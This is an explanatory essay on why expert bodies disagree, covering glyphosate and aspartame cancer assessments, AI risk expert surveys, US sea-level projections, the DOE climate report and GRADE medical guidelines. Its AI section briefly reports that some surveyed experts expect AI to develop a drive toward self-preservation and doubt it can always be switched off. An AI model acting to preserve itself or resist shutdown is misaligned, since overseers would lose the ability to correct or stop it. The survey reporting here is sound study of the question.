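However, the difference between hazard and risk doesn't explain the whole dispute. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017) gives the view of staff at EFSA and a German government institute who worked on the EU assessment. They point out that a hazard belongs to the substance itself, so every evaluation should find the same one. The EU assessors looked for a hazard and concluded that the evidence did not show glyphosate to be a carcinogen even in animals, so they and IARC answered the same question differently.

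### Which studies counted

IARC relies on published research. It uses companies' unpublished studies only when a regulator has published a summary of them. Regulators require companies to test their own products and submit the full reports.

Benbrook counted the genotoxicity tests that the EPA and IARC cited in their main tables. Genotoxicity, or damage to genetic material, is one way a chemical can cause cancer.

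| Substance tested | Company tests with a positive result | Published tests with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate | 1 of 52 | 35 of 52 |
| Commercial products | 0 of 43 | 49 of 65 |
| AMPA, which forms when glyphosate breaks down | none done | 5 of 5 |
| Total | 1 of 95 | 89 of 122 |

IARC's tables listed 118 tests, and the EPA cited 51 of them. Of those 51, 24 were on commercial products, and the EPA gave those little weight.

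The gap between 1% and 73% is partly due to the choice of tests. More than half of the company tests (51 of 95) checked for mutations in bacteria, which glyphosate almost never causes, whoever runs the test. The EPA requires only one such test for an active ingredient. Academic researchers preferred to test directly for DNA damage. Tests of this kind make up 68 of the 122 published tests and 59 of the 89 positive results, but only two of the company tests.

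But a large gap remains when both groups used the same kind of test. One common test detects stray fragments of chromosomes in the cells of exposed mammals. Companies reported positive results in 1 of 29 such tests, and published papers in 10 of 20. Benbrook notes that company scientists sometimes saw an effect but classed the test as negative, for example because the dose was excessive or had poisoned the cells in some other way. The published results may be biased too, since academics are less likely to publish a study that finds no effect. Nobody knows how many company or academic tests remain unreported.

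Benbrook has an interest in the outcome because he has been an expert witness since 2016 for people suing over Roundup and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. He disclosed this in the paper and wrote that the lawyers had no role in it. His counts come from the agencies' own tables, so anyone can check them. The larger limitation is that the counts weight careful and careless tests equally, so they show what each agency read but can't establish which agency was right.

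The regulators defend their choices. In 2019 the EPA called its evaluation "more robust" than IARC's because IARC considers only published data, according to passages that Bayer quotes. Tarazona and colleagues argue that the positive results in live mammals came from injecting glyphosate into the abdomen, often at nearly lethal doses, so dying cells could explain the broken DNA. EPA (2020) also discounted some positive results from cells in laboratory dishes, because it already had enough evidence that such effects do not lead to genetic damage in living animals.

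The two sides are closer on commercial products. Tarazona and colleagues accept that some of these products, or an ingredient in them other than glyphosate, might damage genes, and they want regulators to address this. More data could settle that part of the dispute. Environmental Health News' *New analysis raises questions about EPA's classification on glyphosate weed killer* reports that the EPA did not begin working with the US National Toxicology Program to compare the products with pure glyphosate until 2016, about 42 years after the first ones went on sale. Early results showed that the products killed cells at much lower concentrations than pure glyphosate did, but this does not establish that they damage genes.

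### What four mice can show

The EU assessors also had five long-term animal studies that IARC had not considered, because IARC worked from regulators' summaries published in 1993 and 2004. Tarazona and colleagues list statistically significant increases in some tumours with rising dose in both of the extra mouse studies. The EU assessors therefore saw more results of the kind that had worried IARC but still judged that glyphosate had not caused the tumours, so the difference here came from the weight they gave the results.

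A 1993 mouse study that both agencies used shows how this can happen. Researchers divided 200 male mice into four equal groups and fed them 0, 100, 300 or 1,000 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight each day. Four mice developed haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, and all four were in the highest-dose group.

One way to judge this is to compare the high-dose group with the untreated mice. If glyphosate has no effect, the four tumours were equally likely to appear in any of these 100 mice. The probability that all four would be in the high-dose group is 50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97, or about 5.9%. Scientists usually require a probability below 5% to call a result statistically significant, so this result is not significant.

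The other way is to look for a trend across all four groups. Now the tumours could have appeared in any of the 200 mice, and the probability that all four would be in the high-dose group is 50/200 × 49/199 × 48/198 × 47/197, or about 0.4%. The result is now highly significant. (Both calculations ignore differences in how long the mice lived.)

IARC relied on the trend. The EU assessors gave more weight to the failed comparison with untreated mice and to the number of tumours, which was within the range the laboratory had previously seen in untreated mice. In another study, none of 49 male mice developed this cancer at nearly five times the dose.

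Each approach has merit. A trend test uses more of the data and is better at detecting rare tumours. But assessors who look for trends in many kinds of tumour, in both sexes and in a dozen studies, will find a few by chance. A larger study designed to look for this one cancer could show who was right about it.

The agencies disagreed in a similar way about the studies of people, even though both had the same ones. Some case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't, had found a link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, but a cohort study, which follows a large group over time, had not. IARC called the human evidence "limited". Most of the EU's experts called it very limited and gave more weight to the cohort study. Case-control studies often depend on what patients remember about their exposure. A cohort study can miss an effect if few of its members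 fall ill, so following the cohort for longer would help.

### Thresholds and values

IARC and the EU had almost the same threshold on paper. The EU uses a United Nations system for classifying chemicals, which borrowed IARC's definition of limited evidence. Under that definition, a causal link is credible, but chance, bias or some other factor could also explain the association. In practice, the EU assessors wanted results to agree across studies before calling glyphosate a carcinogen, while IARC accepted significant trends in some of the studies.

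IARC is not always the stricter of the two. Tarazona and colleagues compared the classifications of 53 pesticides that had gone through both systems. About half were equivalent. The EU was stricter on 14 and IARC on 11, although 8 of those 11 came from recent IARC reviews. (The published counts add up to 54, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

Lowering a threshold catches more real dangers but also produces more false alarms. Experiments can't settle which mistake is worse, because that depends on how much one cares about farm workers' health, the cost of food or the livelihoods of farmers. Mammography panels face the same problem when they weigh cancers found early against needless biopsies.

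### Sponsors and a retracted review

Experts within the same agency can also disagree. Environmental Health News reports that some scientists in the EPA's own research office, and some on an expert panel the EPA convened, criticized the agency's classification of glyphosate. A different choice of assessors might have produced a different result. Benbrook, Mesnage and Sawyer (2023) report that a US federal appeals court threw out the EPA's assessment of glyphosate's risks to human health in 2022 and told the agency to re-examine the evidence.

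Monsanto's influence on the research is a separate concern. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review concluding that Roundup and glyphosate posed no health risk to people. The journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted it in late 2025. According to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025), editor Martin van den Berg had concerns about the authors' independence and the integrity of the cancer studies they presented. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2026) lists some of the retraction notice's reasons, including that the authors may have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto and that it was unclear which parts of the article Monsanto employees had written. U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems* quotes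 van den Berg as also complaining that the review was "based solely on unpublished studies from Monsanto" and ignored other long-term studies. The campaign group states outright that Monsanto employees ghostwrote the review, which goes further than the reasons Nestle lists.

In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues called for the journal to reverse the retraction. They argue that the notice identified no scientific error, that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and that later reviewers with access to those studies reached similar conclusions. They add that New York Medical College looked into the ghostwriting claim and found no support for it. Ten of the 66 authors disclosed jobs, consulting or legal work connected with glyphosate.

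The retraction is little evidence on whether glyphosate causes cancer, and according to Borgert and colleagues, van den Berg took no position on that question. The article reviewed earlier studies, which regulators had read themselves, and EFSA concluded in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment. Still, companies paid for most of the tests that the EPA relied on, and the EPA's careful reading will not reassure someone who distrusts those tests.

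### Aspartame: two answers on the same day

In July 2023 two bodies linked to the World Health Organization (WHO) gave different-sounding answers about aspartame, the sweetener in many diet drinks. IARC classified it as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", one step below its category for glyphosate. The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), run jointly by the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 2.8 grams for a 70-kilogram adult.

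IARC and JECFA announced their findings together in IARC's press release *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) and published a joint summary. National authorities could then explain the difference to the public. In Ireland, for example, FSAI's *Aspartame* (2023) explained that IARC had assessed the strength of the evidence that aspartame could cause cancer, while JECFA had assessed the risk from eating it in food.

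Their views of the human evidence also differed slightly. IARC called it "limited". A WHO official said JECFA had found it "not convincing" and wanted longer studies and randomised trials, according to Perfumer & Flavorist's *IARC x WHO Release Aspartame Hazard and Risk Assessment Results*. The two descriptions are compatible, since IARC uses "limited" for evidence that chance or bias might explain.

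The WHO had also given two answers on glyphosate, but at different times. The year after IARC's classification, a joint FAO and WHO meeting on pesticide residues concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk through the diet, though it could not rule out that very high doses cause cancer in mice. By then the two findings already looked like a contradiction. Aspartame was an easier case because IARC's finding was weaker, which left the two bodies less to reconcile. But publishing together takes little effort, and it lets two bodies explain that they asked different questions, a difference that more data would not remove.

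### Why AI experts disagree

A Delphi study identifies what experts still disagree about after answering the same questions and seeing each other's reasons. The organisers collect answers anonymously, show everyone the results, and let people revise their answers in the next round. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study with three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

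The experts considered 24 risks, and for most questions each person rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical, affordable safety measures, that figure fell to 12%, and only five risks stayed above 10%. Adding these figures would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because a single event could count under several risks.

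Panels reach different conclusions partly because they define catastrophe differently. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but one of those tournaments counted only events that killed at least 800 million people. Much of the hundredfold difference between the tournament figures and the study's own estimates comes from the definition, so a minister who compared them directly might overestimate how much the experts disagreed. Some of the difference may come from who answered. Specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme events than people with a good forecasting record, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. About 79% of the experts in the study were from Europe or North America. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design but,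 according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the results.

Saeri and colleagues divide the remaining disagreement into two main kinds. Experts disagree about who is vulnerable to each risk, which is largely an empirical question that better evidence could in principle resolve. They also disagree about who is responsible, which is largely a normative question about what people ought to do. For example, experts may know exactly what a cloud computing company does and still disagree about whether it should answer for harm caused by AI agents running on its machines.

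The experts also differed sharply on how likely the worst outcomes are. That is a question of fact, but for risks such as misaligned AI there is no historical record, and the most convincing data would come from a catastrophe. More studies of near misses and of models' behaviour could narrow the range of estimates, but probably wouldn't bring the experts into full agreement.

Some misunderstandings remained after three rounds. When Saeri and colleagues asked who was responsible for risks to the welfare of AI systems, some experts took the question to be about harm to the systems, and others took it to be about harm to people.

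In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed people to find the beliefs behind disagreement about whether AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The 111 respondents, about 10% of those invited, were mostly academic researchers. Their answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, believing that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. People in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

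In Field's survey, respondents who knew less about AI safety research tended to be less worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, in which case sharing information would help.

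The evidence for this is fairly weak. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation) had a correlation of only 0.23 with rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers made up about 9% of respondents, at most ten or so people, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

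Field also tested whether reading would change people's minds. Respondents gave their opinions, read a short passage about AI, and answered the same questions again. Their opinions hardly changed, whether they read an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell or an ordinary news article. If people disagreed mainly because they lacked information, one would expect the argument to have had more effect, though five minutes of reading is a weak test.

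## What happens when national climate assessments depart from the IPCC?

Over the past decade, American climate assessments have departed from the IPCC's in two very different ways. Federal and Californian scientists told planners to consider much higher sea levels than the IPCC thought likely, and most of the gap between the estimates closed as the evidence improved. Then, in July 2025, the US Department of Energy published a report by five hand-picked authors who played down the harm from greenhouse gases. Within six months, President Trump had ordered the government to withdraw from the IPCC.

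### How far the sea could rise by 2100

In 2013 the IPCC projected a likely rise in global sea level this century of 0.28–0.60 m if countries cut emissions deeply and 0.53–0.97 m if emissions stayed very high (*Past and future sea-level rise along the coast of North Carolina, USA*, 2014). In 2017 a US interagency task force published planning scenarios ranging from 0.3 to 2.5 m (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, 2023). The California Ocean Protection Council's *State of California Sea-Level Rise Guidance* (2018) went higher still for the state's coast, with an extreme scenario, labelled H++, of a rise of more than 10 feet (about 3 m).

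The next assessments were much closer together. ICCI's *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report* lists the ranges from the IPCC's 2021 report, which said that 2 m could not be ruled out. The US task force lowered its highest scenario to 2 m in 2022, and the California Ocean Protection Council's *State of California Sea Level Rise Guidance* (2024) adopted the federal scenarios.

| Assessment | Rise by 2100 | What the figures cover | Starting point |
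|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2013 | 0.28–0.60 m (low emissions); 0.53–0.97 m (very high) | Roughly the central two-thirds of outcomes, without ice-sheet collapse | Restated for the 21st century; the IPCC used 1986–2005 |
| US task force, 2017 | 0.3–2.5 m | Six scenarios, from lowest to highest plausible | 2000 |
| California, 2018 (San Francisco Bay) | 0.3–0.7 m (low emissions); 0.5–1.0 m (high); about 3 m (extreme) | Central two-thirds, plus a worst case with no stated probability | 2000 |
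| IPCC, 2021 | 0.28–0.55 m (very low emissions); 0.63–1.01 m (very high); 2 m not ruled out | At least two-thirds of outcomes from the better-understood processes, plus a separate worst case | 1995–2014 |
| US task force, 2022 | 0.3–2.0 m | Five scenarios, from lowest to highest plausible | 2000 |
| California, 2024 | 0.3–2.0 m | The same five scenarios, adjusted for the state's coast | 2000 |

The task force's highest scenario was 1.5 m above the top of the IPCC's 2013 range because the two groups were trying to describe different things and treated the ice sheets differently. Their different starting points hardly matter. Global sea level rose by about 10 cm in the 30 years after 1993, so moving the starting point by five years changes a projection by less than 2 cm. Emissions don't explain the gap either, because the top of the IPCC's range already assumed very high emissions.

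The IPCC meant that the sea had about a one-in-three chance of ending up outside its range, and therefore roughly a one-in-six chance of rising above it. The range doesn't show how far above. This may not matter to someone designing a park that can flood now and then, but it matters a great deal to someone choosing a site for a hospital. The task force wanted to help with the second kind of decision and estimated how high the sea could plausibly rise, so its 2.5 m and the IPCC's 97 cm could both be right.

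Many planners misunderstood the IPCC's sea-level projections. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that relied on the 2013 figures and had no IPCC author on the team. Four of the teams thought the IPCC's "likely" range had a 90% chance of containing the actual sea level. Their readers would have put the chance of sea level exceeding that range at about 5%, when the IPCC meant closer to 17%.

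### Why ice sheets drove the projections apart

Much of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves around its edge hold it back. If warming breaks up the shelves, the ice behind them could slide into the ocean faster. Some scientists think this would also expose ice cliffs so tall that they would collapse under their own weight, leaving new cliffs that would collapse in turn. Researchers disagree about whether this chain of collapses, called marine ice cliff instability, would happen on a large scale, and few models include it.

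The IPCC's 2013 range excluded the collapse of these parts of Antarctica. The IPCC added, with medium confidence, that a collapse could raise the sea by up to several tenths of a metre more. In 2016, Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a model that included collapsing ice cliffs. With very high emissions, its median estimates of Antarctica's contribution by 2100 were 64 to 105 cm, according to the California Coastal Commission's *Sea Level Rise Policy Guidance* (2024). The US task force drew on this model, and on other attempts to estimate the physical maximum, for its 2.5 m scenario.

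California's worst case for sea level rise was higher than the federal one, partly because the state is far from Antarctica. A large ice sheet's gravity pulls the surrounding ocean toward it. When the ice melts, the water it had drawn in moves away, so the sea rises more on distant coasts. For every foot that West Antarctic ice adds to the global average, the sea rises about 1.25 feet in California.

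Its scientists were still wary of relying on a new model. They kept the extreme scenario separate from their main projections and gave it no probability, and the state recommended it only for decisions where people could tolerate very little risk. But California's Fourth Climate Assessment, in preparation at about the same time, built the same study's Antarctic results directly into its projections, according to the California Ocean Protection Council.

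The national and state scientists had good reasons to look beyond the IPCC. Garner, Weiss and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections*, collected projections from 74 studies and found that the upper estimates in individual studies were generally higher than the IPCC's. They suggest that the studies and the IPCC reported different parts of the probability distribution, or that groups that need consensus tend towards cautious conclusions. The IPCC's 2007 report gave a range of only 18–59 cm because it left out faster flow from the ice sheets, which its authors did not think they could estimate. The weakness of the 2017 scenarios was that their highest figure depended so heavily on one model.

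### How the gap narrowed

In 2021 DeConto and colleagues revised that model. With better physics and updated climate data, surface melting in the model started about 25 years later, which cut the median Antarctic contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 to 34 cm. This removed much of the support for the highest American scenarios. In the 2024 guidance, California's scientists judged that the H++ scenario was no longer physically plausible because it assumed too much sea-level rise too soon.

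The IPCC also changed its approach in its 2021 report, which projected sea level with four different treatments of the ice sheets and reported the full spread between them. As a simplified example, suppose one method puts the central two-thirds of outcomes between 0.5 and 0.9 m, and another between 0.7 and 1.3 m. The reported range would be 0.5 to 1.3 m. Under either method, the outcome has at least a two-thirds chance of falling in that range, which gets wider as the methods disagree more.

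The 2021 IPCC report based its likely ranges on two of the methods. It added the other two, a model with collapsing ice cliffs and a survey of ice-sheet experts, to produce a second set of projections with low confidence. Kopp and colleagues, several of whom worked on the report, explain that it put both sets in the same tables and figures because many planners seemed to have missed the 2013 caveat. This improvement came partly from California and New York City, which had already published a worst case next to their main projections.

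The US task force then built its 2022 scenarios from the IPCC's projections. It took the thousands of simulated paths behind those projections, chose five target heights for 2100 (0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m), and kept the paths that came within 2 cm of each target. A planner can therefore look up which emissions and ice-sheet behaviour produced the paths in each scenario.

This also lets planners see how much sea level projections still depend on ice loss. Counting only the better-understood processes, the chance of more than 1 m of rise by 2100 is about 5% if the world warms by 3°C, and the chance of more than 2 m is below 0.1% at every level of warming considered. With very high emissions and rapid ice loss, the chance of more than 2 m is 8%. Scientists have not settled which of the two estimates for 2 m is the better guide, but the same guidance now includes both.

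The agreement between the assessments is weaker evidence than it looks. The American scenarios match the IPCC's range because the task force used the IPCC's projections, including the shared climate model runs behind them. Some people also worked on both. Robert Kopp, for example, worked on the IPCC's 2021 report and several American assessments, and was an outside reviewer of California's 2024 guidance. If the IPCC has misjudged the ice sheets, the American scenarios probably contain the same mistake.

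Weinkle makes a harsher criticism in *History of US sea level rise scenarios*, arguing that the federal scenarios have barely changed since 2012 and only the reasons given for them have. The 2 m figure dates from 2008 and originally required the ice to speed up quickly to extreme limits. This history suggests that planners had become attached to a round number. But the task force dropped its 2.5 m scenario when the main study behind it changed, and the current guidance states the assumptions needed to reach 2 m. A planner who finds those assumptions far-fetched can choose a lower scenario.

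### Local plans

Changes in the IPCC's sea-level projections take years to reach the people who build sea walls. Garner, Sosa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating knowledge gaps in sea-level rise assessments from the United States*, compared local assessments with the IPCC's 2021 projections for the same places. Their *Database of US Regional Sea-level Rise Assessment Reports (Current for 2021)* contains nearly 400 projections from 31 reports, covering 54 locations. In at least 56% of the communities, the local assessment's upper estimate was lower than the IPCC's.

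Some of the underestimates were due to timing, though *Half of US coastal communities underestimate sea level risks* (2023), AGU's press release for the study, makes them sound like a widespread mistake. The database includes reports published up to the end of 2021, and the IPCC's report came out in August of that year, so most local experts could not have used it.

Timing does not explain the differences between regions. In the Northeast and West, about four-fifths of the projections for 2100 gave a range. In the South, 88% gave a single number, and none extended beyond 2100. Scientists had been publishing ranges for decades before the 2021 report, so Southern planners could already have known that projections were uncertain. A town that plans for one average figure has no estimate of the worst case, whichever assessment the figure came from.

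### The Department of Energy's five authors

A 1990 law requires the US government to produce a National Climate Assessment at least every four years, and the fifth came out in 2023. The second departure began in April 2025, when the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists who were working on the sixth. It later took down the website that hosted the earlier editions.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers for a new Climate Working Group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). They were John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all well-known critics of mainstream climate assessments. They drafted their report in about two months, and the Department of Energy published it in July 2025 as *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on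 the U.S. Climate*.

The five authors accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that the warming would probably do less economic damage than people commonly believe and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. They argued that many climate models exaggerate warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that American tide gauges show no obvious acceleration in sea-level rise. They also emphasised that extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow, and that American policies would have too small an effect on the global climate to detect.

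On the day the energy department released the report, the EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding" and cited the five authors' work. The finding, which determined that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, was the legal basis for the EPA's limits on emissions from cars and power plants.

### What the reviewers found

Outside scientists reviewed the report only after it was public. More than 85 of them, led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a response of over 400 pages in September 2025. They concluded that the five-author report misrepresented studies, selected data that suited its argument, made basic errors and was unfit to guide policy.

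The reviewers were volunteers who organised themselves to answer the report, so the size of the group proves little. Their specific complaints are better evidence, because readers can check them against the original studies. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, for instance, objected to the report's use of a figure from a 2019 paper he had led. The report used the figure to argue that past models had overestimated the build-up of carbon dioxide, but did not mention the paper's main finding, that most of those models had predicted warming well.

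The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published their own assessment the same month. They reviewed the evidence that had appeared since 2009 rather than going through the five authors' report point by point, and concluded that the original endangerment finding was accurate and the case for it had strengthened. They funded the study themselves and finished it in time for the EPA's public consultation. The EPA therefore had two assessments of the same question from American experts, with opposite implications for its proposal.

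### The court and the final decision

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 sets rules for outside groups that advise the US government. An agency has to balance the viewpoints on such a committee, hold its meetings in public and make its records available. Congress wanted to prevent officials from taking policy advice from a private circle of allies.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *‘Secret’ Group Led Broad Climate Rule Rollback, Lawsuit Says*, 2025). The Department of Energy replied that the five researchers had met only to exchange facts, which the law allows. Wright disbanded the group in September, before it published a revised report. By December the government had stopped contesting the claim that it broke the law, and a judge ordered the department to hand over its records on the group (Clark, *Judge orders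 DOE to release records on climate working group*, 2025).

On 30 January 2026, Judge William Young ruled that the group was an advisory committee and that the department had formed it unlawfully (Bloomberg Law, *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares*, 2026). "These violations are now established as a matter of law," he wrote, as quoted by Lisa Friedman of The New York Times. The ruling covers how the department obtained its advice and doesn't settle whether the five authors were right about the climate.

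The EPA repealed the endangerment finding two weeks later. It now argued mainly that the Clean Air Act does not allow it to regulate greenhouse gases for their effect on the global climate. It also argued that limiting vehicle emissions would be futile because the effect would be so small. In July, the states, cities and campaign groups challenging the repeal noted that the EPA had based its futility argument on the five authors' draft in its proposal, but "purported to eschew reliance on that report" in the final rule. Menton (2026) quotes the passage in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, while supporting the repeal and describing the five as leading experts in the field.

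The challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the EPA could redo its analysis, which they say relied on previously undisclosed methods and data. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) describes a similar complaint from environmental and health groups about the agency's procedures. Meanwhile, the repeal has continued to affect policy. Earthjustice's *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court* (2026) reported in September that the EPA had weakened its standards for vehicles and was doing the same for power plants. The report helped launch a policy that no longer officially depends on it, so refuting the report would not be enough to reverse the policy.

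### Leaving the IPCC

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the US government to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. For UN bodies, this meant ending participation and funding as far as the law allowed. The government had already stayed away from an IPCC meeting in China in February 2025.

American scientists can still write for the IPCC because observer organisations can also nominate authors, and a group of American universities set up an alliance to do this. But the government has withdrawn from the sessions that approve the summaries, so a later administration will find it easier to reject future summaries than the 2021 one, which American delegates helped to approve. The other governments will also have to agree on the wording without hearing American objections, some of which might have been sound.

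### The case for a second opinion

Wright and the five authors presented the report as a second opinion. The authors explained in the preface that they had concentrated on subjects that had a serious research literature but that recent assessments had played down or left out. Wright wrote in the foreword that he had not controlled their conclusions.

The history of sea-level projections gives this argument some support. In each of its first three reports, from 1990 to 2001, the IPCC judged that a major collapse in West Antarctica this century was unlikely. By 2007, after surprising observations of the ice, it no longer thought it could estimate how fast the ice would flow. A large panel can be wrong for a long time, and people outside it may notice first. In that case, though, the IPCC had underestimated the danger.

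The five authors also had a point when they criticised researchers for relying on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Kopp and colleagues had written in 2023 that the highest scenario in the IPCC's report had a low probability and that current policies lead to emissions well below it. Anyone who accepts this should also give less weight to 2 m of sea-level rise, which is only plausible with high emissions. But the criticism was already in the mainstream literature, and California's guidance tells planners to use its 2 m scenario with caution for much the same reason.

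Their argument about tide gauges is less convincing. Sea level on any one coast goes up and down for years at a time as winds and currents shift. According to the California Ocean Protection Council, the sea off California hardly rose between 1993 and 2008 and then rose substantially over the next 15 years, because natural cycles first hid the trend and then added to it. The global average has less of this noise, and it is now rising about three times as fast as it did in the 20th century, which a reader could easily miss by looking only at the American gauges.

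The larger problem is that Wright chose the five researchers for their doubts. Such a group can show which objections exist, but its members' agreement with each other is very little evidence of how strong those objections are. Erin Murphy, a lawyer for the Environmental Defense Fund, also said that internal emails showed political appointees passing instructions to the researchers. Murphy was arguing one side of the case, but if that description is accurate, it contradicts Wright's assurance. And because the White House had dismissed the team writing the National Climate Assessment, nobody was preparing an official assessment that readers could compare with the researchers' report.

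### Telling the two kinds apart

When two assessments differ, the most useful check is to try to explain the difference from their stated choices. This is fairly easy for sea level. The task force's 2.5 m is higher than the IPCC's 97 cm because it represents the highest plausible outcome instead of the likely range, and because it includes the 2016 ice-cliff model. The five authors' conclusions are harder to trace because they depended on which studies the authors picked from a very large literature, and the authors gave no rule for picking them.

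It also helps to check whether an assessment changes when its evidence does. An alarming projection would have helped justify the California government's strong climate policies, but the state lowered its worst case for sea-level rise from about 3 m to 2 m after the model behind the estimate changed. The EPA, by contrast, kept its conclusion after dropping the report it had first cited in support.

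Both of those checks take time, but on the day a report comes out, a reader can at least find out who chose the authors and who saw the draft. For California's 2024 guidance, an independent science trust convened the experts, outside scientists reviewed their chapter, and the public had 45 days to comment before the state adopted the guidance. The energy department asked for public comments only after publishing its report, when the EPA was already using it.

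None of these checks can establish which assessment is correct. California's careful process produced an extreme scenario in 2018 that its own scientists rejected six years later, while the five authors were right that the highest emissions scenario is unlikely. Readers still have to judge each claim on its evidence, but they have more to check and less reason for trust when a government chooses its experts for their views and publishes before outside review.

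## What happens when health bodies issue competing guidelines?

Unlike climate assessments, medical guidelines tell doctors and patients what to do. Two panels can therefore agree on the facts and still give different advice, as American panels have done for years on breast cancer screening. Since 2025, American officials and paediatricians have also given conflicting advice on childhood vaccines, but much of that dispute is about who should give it.

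### From evidence to recommendation

Most guideline panels use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an international group began developing in 2000. Over 90 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted it, according to *The GRADE evidence-to-decision framework*. Panels that use GRADE rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of their recommendations.

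A panel starts with a precise question. *Core GRADE 1*, a guide to the method, divides the question into four parts: the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcomes. A panel might ask whether women at average risk of breast cancer should start having mammograms at 40 instead of 50, and judge the answer by false alarms and deaths from breast cancer.

The panel then rates the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. The panel lowers the rating by one or two levels for each serious problem it finds:

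| Problem | What it means |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the results |
| Inconsistency | The studies disagree with each other |
| Indirectness | The studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question |
| Imprecision | The studies were too small to give a clear answer |
| Publication bias | Researchers probably left some unfavourable results unpublished |

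Suppose the question is about women over 70, and the only trials enrolled a few hundred people in their fifties. The panel might take off one level for indirectness and another for imprecision, leaving the evidence at low certainty. It can also raise the rating of observational studies if, for instance, the effect is very large or grows with the dose. Doctors followed these steps in *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on food allergy in children.

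Next, the panel decides what to recommend. A strong recommendation means most patients should follow it. *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions* explains that a weak or "conditional" recommendation means the right choice may depend on what the patient cares about. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) advise panels to begin with patients' values, including the smallest difference patients would think important, and generally to make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate.

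High certainty doesn't guarantee a strong recommendation, though. A panel might be sure that a drug prevents one headache a year and causes some weight gain, but patients could reasonably disagree about whether to take it.

Panels make these judgements visible by filling in an evidence-to-decision table. The example below is for starting mammograms at 40 instead of 50 and uses estimates from the US Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Breast Cancer* (2024). The Task Force has its own grading system, but it also rates certainty separately from the size of the benefit.

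| Criterion | Starting at 40 instead of 50, per 1,000 women screened every two years |
|---|---|
| How serious is the problem? | Breast cancer killed an estimated 43,170 American women in 2023, and new cases among women in their forties rose by 2% a year from 2015 to 2019 |
| Desirable effects | About 1.3 more deaths averted |
| Undesirable effects | About 500 more false alarms and 2 more cancers that would never have caused trouble |
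| Certainty | Moderate, for the overall benefit of screening women aged 40 to 74 |
| Values | Some women mind false alarms much more than others |
| Costs | About 4,900 more mammograms; the Task Force does not consider their cost |
| Equity | About 1.8 more deaths averted per 1,000 Black women, who are about 40% more likely than white women to die of the disease |
| Acceptability and feasibility | Clinics already offer mammograms to women in their forties |

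Because no formula turns the rows into a recommendation, two panels could write the same figures in every row and still disagree. A reader could then see that they disagreed about values or costs.

### When to start having mammograms

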